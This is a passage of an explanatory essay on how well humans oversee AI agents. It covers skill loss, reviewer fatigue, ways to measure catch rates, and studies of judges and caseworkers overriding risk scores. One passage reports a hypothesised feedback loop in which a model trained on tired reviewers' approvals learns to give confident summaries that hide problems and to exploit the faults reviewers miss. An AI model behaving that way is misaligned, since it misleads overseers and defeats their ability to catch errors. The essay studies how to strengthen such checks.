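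An experiment with school students provides better evidence that the tool's design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or without AI. Both AI systems used GPT-4, now an old model.

| | Practice results, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
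|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The tutor avoided most of the harm but did not clearly improve what students could do alone. Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but worse in the exam. A manager who judges a junior developer by output could therefore make the same mistake as a teacher who looked only at the practice scores.

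Experienced staff also use AI to learn. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in 2025 and found that their two most common uses of Claude were fixing errors and learning about existing code. A developer who asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar part of the checkout code may well understand more of it than she would have without help.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

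Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who oversees an agent needs to understand the task, know what the agent is doing, and think critically when a decision arises. In their account, delegation gives overseers fewer chances to practise the task, and long periods of easy approvals encourage quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues see this as the irony that Bainbridge described in control rooms.

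They also describe how this could make the agents themselves worse. Developers train models partly on human feedback. If a tired reviewer tends to approve a short, confident summary and question a longer one that admits a problem, and the developer treats approval as a sign of good work, training will favour confident summaries. Those are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of feedback is even worse. In the worst case, a model could learn which faults reviewers tend to miss.

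The first part of the argument has some support, but much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do their work, and few studies follow people whose job is to oversee agents. The distinction matters because careful review is also practice. A developer who reads agents' code closely all day may get better at finding faults while getting slower at writing code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But a useful tool should reduce mental effort during a task, and that reduction alone doesn't show lasting harm. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown it in a commercial agent.

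Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. The difference is real, but developers have already adapted to agents in some useful ways, such as turning repeated corrections into tests. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but point out that people often don't read them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

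The objection that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary is harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues say that it relies on abilities nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway. But a firm can reduce human review even with an imperfect agent, if the agent makes fewer costly mistakes without a tired reviewer than with one. Automated checks may already have made this possible on some tasks.

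### Remedies and how well they have been tested

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions and give them better information for each. A US primary care study cited by Mitchell and colleagues supports asking for fewer decisions. In it, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved more complicated patients. Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge an agent's requests better when they get fewer of them.

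More direct evidence supports having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so vendors have little reason to offer them. The head of accounts could do this for a few invoices a day, deciding whether each one is payable before she opens the agent's draft.

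Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts, and rotation between supervising AI and doing the same work without it. These precautions are sensible and come from other jobs with long periods of monitoring, but they have not been tested on people who supervise AI agents. The English screening trial shows that a plausible cure for fatigue may make no difference. Rotation also adds work, because the person who takes over a long task has to learn what has happened so far.

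Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals concern the employer more than the supervisor. A person who benefits when the AI's work goes through should not be the one who approves it, and nobody should have an output target that penalizes careful checking. A firm could also track whether people approve faster or disagree less over time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may adapt to the measure, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it unread.

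The case for regular practice without AI is clearer than the case for rotation, because practice exercises the skill that might fade. If agents double what a developer produces in an hour, working without them for four hours of a 40-hour week reduces her output by only 5%. The practice should include the skills that seem most likely to fade, such as tracing a fault through several systems, and not just writing a function from memory. No trial has shown how many hours are enough, or whether the practice makes people better at supervising agents.

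Protecting juniors' learning has the best experimental support, though most of the evidence comes from students and short tasks. At the shop, a new developer might write the first version of a small change by hand, ask an AI system for hints when stuck, and then compare the result with an agent's version. Later she could review agents' changes with a senior colleague who asks her to explain why each one works. This takes longer than letting an agent do the job, so her manager has to accept lower output for a while.

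According to Financial Express, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Total technical hiring grew, but it would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires the same. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

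People usually develop that judgement by doing the work for several years. One company can hire experienced supervisors from elsewhere, but if most companies do so, fewer people will get the early jobs where they could learn it. A company that trains beginners also risks losing them to a competitor once they become useful, so the shortage of experienced supervisors could grow even if every company expects it.

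## Testing whether the human check works

An experienced supervisor with plenty of time may still miss most of an agent's errors, and a firm can't tell how many she catches from her presence in the process or her approval rate. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 payments and 3% of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects the 30 wrong drafts and approves the other 97%. Someone who rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 wrong drafts and holds up about 29 good ones.

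The override rate, the share of outputs that a person rejects or changes, is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 4% to 1.6%, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped paying attention. A reviewer who never rejects good work and catches 80% of errors has a 4% override rate when the agent's error rate is 5%. Her override rate falls to 1.6% if the agent's error rate drops to 2%, and she then misses four errors per 1,000 outputs. It also falls to 1.6% if the agent doesn't improve but she catches only 32% of errors, and she then misses 34 per 1,000.

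### What gets through, and what the check costs

The number a firm needs is

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If 5% of an agent's 1,000 outputs contain an error, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors misses 10. A reviewer who catches 14%, about the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, misses 43. The agent's error rate matters just as much. If it fell to 1%, even the weaker reviewer would miss fewer than nine errors.

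A reviewer can raise her catch rate by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd, but then somebody has to redo or defend good work. Here are two invented reviewers, each checking 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 20 |
| Share of good outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 1% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 95 | 9 or 10 |
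| Override rate | 13.5% | About 4% |

If each wrong rejection costs $10 and each missed error costs $50, the strict reviewer's mistakes cost $1,450 and the lenient reviewer's about $1,095. If a missed error costs $500 instead, the strict reviewer's mistakes cost $5,950 and the lenient reviewer's about $10,100. The totals are equal when a missed error costs about $86.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports have long done this with threat image projection. The system occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a prohibited item, such as a bomb, to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. It also gives screeners feedback, which they seldom get from ordinary work because real threats are rare.

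At the online shop, a colleague could slip ten faulty drafts a month in among the agent's 600. If the head of accounts catches 16 of the 20 planted in the first two months, her true catch rate is plausibly between 58% and 92%. If she catches 80 of the 100 planted over ten months, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A small firm can therefore find out fairly soon whether its check is nearly useless, but it needs much longer to tell a good reviewer from a slightly better one.

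The result depends on which errors the colleague plants. Suppose the head of accounts catches 95% of obvious errors, such as a duplicate invoice, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a price for the wrong grade of paper. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, she will score 82% on the test, but she will catch just 56% of the agent's real errors if 40% of them are obvious. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of threat items, pooling enough data for statistical analysis, and allowing for each image's difficulty.

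Planted errors can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images appear artificial, which may undermine the test. A screener could learn to spot signs of fakery instead of threats. To test for this, the US aviation authority's plan, Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000), proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections on real threat items and on fictional images. An office could do something similar by mixing real agent errors with invented ones and checking whether reviewers catch both equally often.

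Planting errors also makes reviewers encounter them more often, and people find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. A firm that plants many errors for one week will probably measure a higher catch rate than it gets in an ordinary week. A permanent programme avoids this because the reviewer always works under the same conditions, and it may also keep her more alert.

A permanent programme can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security work, summarises a study that used projected images at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, screeners began to detect a smaller share of prohibited items after ten minutes. The share fell by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on.

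Planting errors takes time, both to prepare them and for reviewers to check the fake cases. Someone also has to make sure that a planted payment cannot go out if the reviewer approves it. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, though not when, or they may think their employer is trying to trap them when they discover the first one.

### A blind second review

A firm that doesn't want to invent errors for the test can have a second person review the same work without seeing the first person's decisions. Comparing the errors each person found gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

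Suppose, for example, that the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, so her catch rate is about 75%. If her 30 errors are about 75% of the total, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 36 different errors, so both reviewers missed about four.

This method assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If the work contains another 20 errors that neither could have noticed, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated price list, the total is 60 and the first reviewer's catch rate is only 50%. The method tends to overstate the catch rates of reviewers with similar training and habits. It also doubles the cost of reviewing each output in the test, and a third person may have to settle disagreements. When errors are rare, the reviewers spend most of their time on correct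 work. At a 1% error rate, both would have to read 4,000 outputs to get a sample of 40 errors.

### Checking against what happened later

Some errors only show up later, such as when a supplier complains about a missing payment or a patient falls ill after a clinic sends them home. A firm can compare decisions with these outcomes instead of relying on another reviewer's opinion, but it may have to wait months for the outcomes, and the decision itself often determines which ones it can see.

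Bail hearings in the United States show the difficulty. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a risk score from an algorithm. If a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, the judge's mistake may come to light, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Employers face it too, because their records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

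Judging an algorithm only by the outcomes that can be observed can make it seem better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and 30 of them would commit an offence if released. The judge notices things not reflected in the score and jails 40 defendants, including 18 who would have offended. Of the 60 she releases, 12 offend. An auditor who sees this 20% offence rate might conclude that it would have stayed the same if an algorithm had released all 100, when it would have been 30%.

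In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's in a court that assigned judges to cases almost at random. The judges saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Misconduct among those defendants shows roughly what would happen if every judge did the same. The researchers used this to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at each judge's own release rate, so a strict judge gained no advantage in the comparison just by releasing fewer people.

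In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues instead randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judge either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. An example with invented numbers shows why this works. In two random groups of 1,000 defendants each, about the same unknown number, N, would behave well on a signature bond.

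| | No recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 560 | 590 |
| Signature bond, behaved badly | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well | N − 560 | N − 590 |

With the recommendation, the judge makes 10 fewer mistakes of one kind and 30 fewer of the other, or 40 fewer in total, whatever N is. The method gives the difference in mistakes with and without the recommendation, but not the number made either way. It also requires a firm to withhold the AI's advice in some cases, which managers may resist if they already believe the advice helps.

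An audit of this kind must also account for what the person was trying to achieve. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that judges consider just punishment and deterrence when sentencing, as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge who departs from a risk score for the sake of punishment or deterrence hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail decisions were easier to study in the city Angelova and colleagues examined, because judges there could legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

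### Comparing people, AI and both

A reviewer may catch many errors but reject so many right answers that the AI would do better without her. To find out, a firm can give comparable cases to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people working with the AI. It can usually test the AI alone on past cases, without acting on its answers.

A study of human checks can miss the main result if it doesn't also test the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading images. With AI, they detected 79% of cancers, compared with 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer, compared with 82%, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. We can't tell from that comparison whether the clinicians added anything to what the AI would have found alone.

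*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small difference.

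Two tasks from a single experiment show how this can go either way:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the human check increased mistakes from 270 to 310 per 1,000. Across the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to ignore it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most workplace checks.

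*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, an early sign that the loss might be disappearing. But the loss reappeared in a much larger set of studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse the research, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

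Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data than the first. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis also found that combining people and AI had no broad advantage over people alone when people outperformed the AI, so the encouraging result for bird photographs may not generalize. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments.

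Some trials fit the average better than others. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. They scored 75% with traditional resources, 82% with an AI system when they gave their opinion first, and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either score with AI help. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two alone. Everyone in that experiment, including the people working without the model, also had recommendations from a conventional planning program.

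A firm can't tell from these averages whether its own human check works, and running its own comparison takes many cases. It would need nearly 700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% accuracy. Staff who know they are in a test may also take more care than usual.

### Child-protection workers who rejected wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced an unusual test of human checking. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The highest-risk cases are labelled "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that its system had calculated some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,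 recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline workers' concerns were justified.

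The workers had information and experience that the faulty calculation could not affect. They had heard the call, could open the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The researchers identified errors by comparing each score with a recalculated one, but some of the underlying information had changed since the call, so not every mismatch was a mistake at the time. The workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory.

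In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured harm to children directly in a randomised trial of a similar tool. The trial covered 4,681 cases, and teams of social workers could consult a risk score in only some of them. With the score available, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool left them more attention for facts it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse, but they could not test this because letting it decide was legally and practically impossible.

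### Judges who overrode risk scores

Angelova and colleagues' results for judges are much less favorable. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random.

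The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so nobody could have identified them from their override rates. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

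The researchers could not reliably say how well each judge had done, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. An employer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer should be very cautious about using them to rank staff.

In Dane County, the algorithm did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings there. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not improve accuracy, and following it automatically would have reduced accuracy, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. Grimon and Mills note that this experiment evaluated only one judge. The two studies also used different algorithms and different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. In Dane County, the recommendations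 were harsher than the judge's decisions, and the comparison counted this against the algorithm.

Average accuracy can hide who benefits from overrides. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research showing that Kentucky judges more often ignored advice to be lenient when defendants were Black than when similar defendants were white. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that increase by departing from it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* recounts that courts in Indiana and Wisconsin have accepted such tools partly because judges remain free to disagree with them. That freedom evidently did harm in Kentucky and good in Virginia.

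### When an override helps

A person has to be quite selective to improve on a good system. If the system makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, someone who overrides it at random spoils nine right answers for every wrong one she corrects. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overriding a decision helps only when the system's chance of being wrong in that case is above 50%, more than five times its average error rate.

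The head of accounts is most likely to find errors in the agent's drafts when she has information that the system lacks. If a supplier has phoned her to say that half a delivery was damaged, she has a very good reason to reject a draft that looks perfect. If she has only reread the documents that the agent used and feels uneasy, she should look for the cause of her unease before rejecting the draft.

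Extra information helps only if reviewers weigh it well. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones, but they gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which barely predicted misconduct. So it is worth recording a short reason for each override and checking later which kinds of reason turned out to be right. If "the supplier phoned" is nearly always right, the shop could have staff log those calls where the agent can read them.

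### Measures worth keeping

The catch rate also determines whether the check is worth its cost. Suppose that the head of accounts spends 20 hours a month on the 600 drafts, at a cost of $800, and that 2% of them contain an error costing $200. The errors would cost $2,400 if nobody caught them, so her check pays for itself only if she catches more than a third. The shop could learn which side of that line she is on from a few months of planted errors, and an organisation with more cases could keep all of these measures:

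| Measure | How to obtain it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for each type of error | Plant errors, or compare two blind reviews | Which errors people miss, and whether fatigue makes it worse |
| Share of good work wrongly rejected | Have someone else review a sample of rejections | Whether the check causes needless delay and rework |
| Error rate in approved work | Re-examine a random sample | How many errors still reach customers |
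| Share of overrides that were right, for each stated reason | Compare them with later outcomes where these are visible | What people know that the system doesn't |
| Accuracy of people alone, AI alone and both | Test all three on the same kinds of past case, and again after a major change of model | Whether the human check improves on the AI's own decisions |
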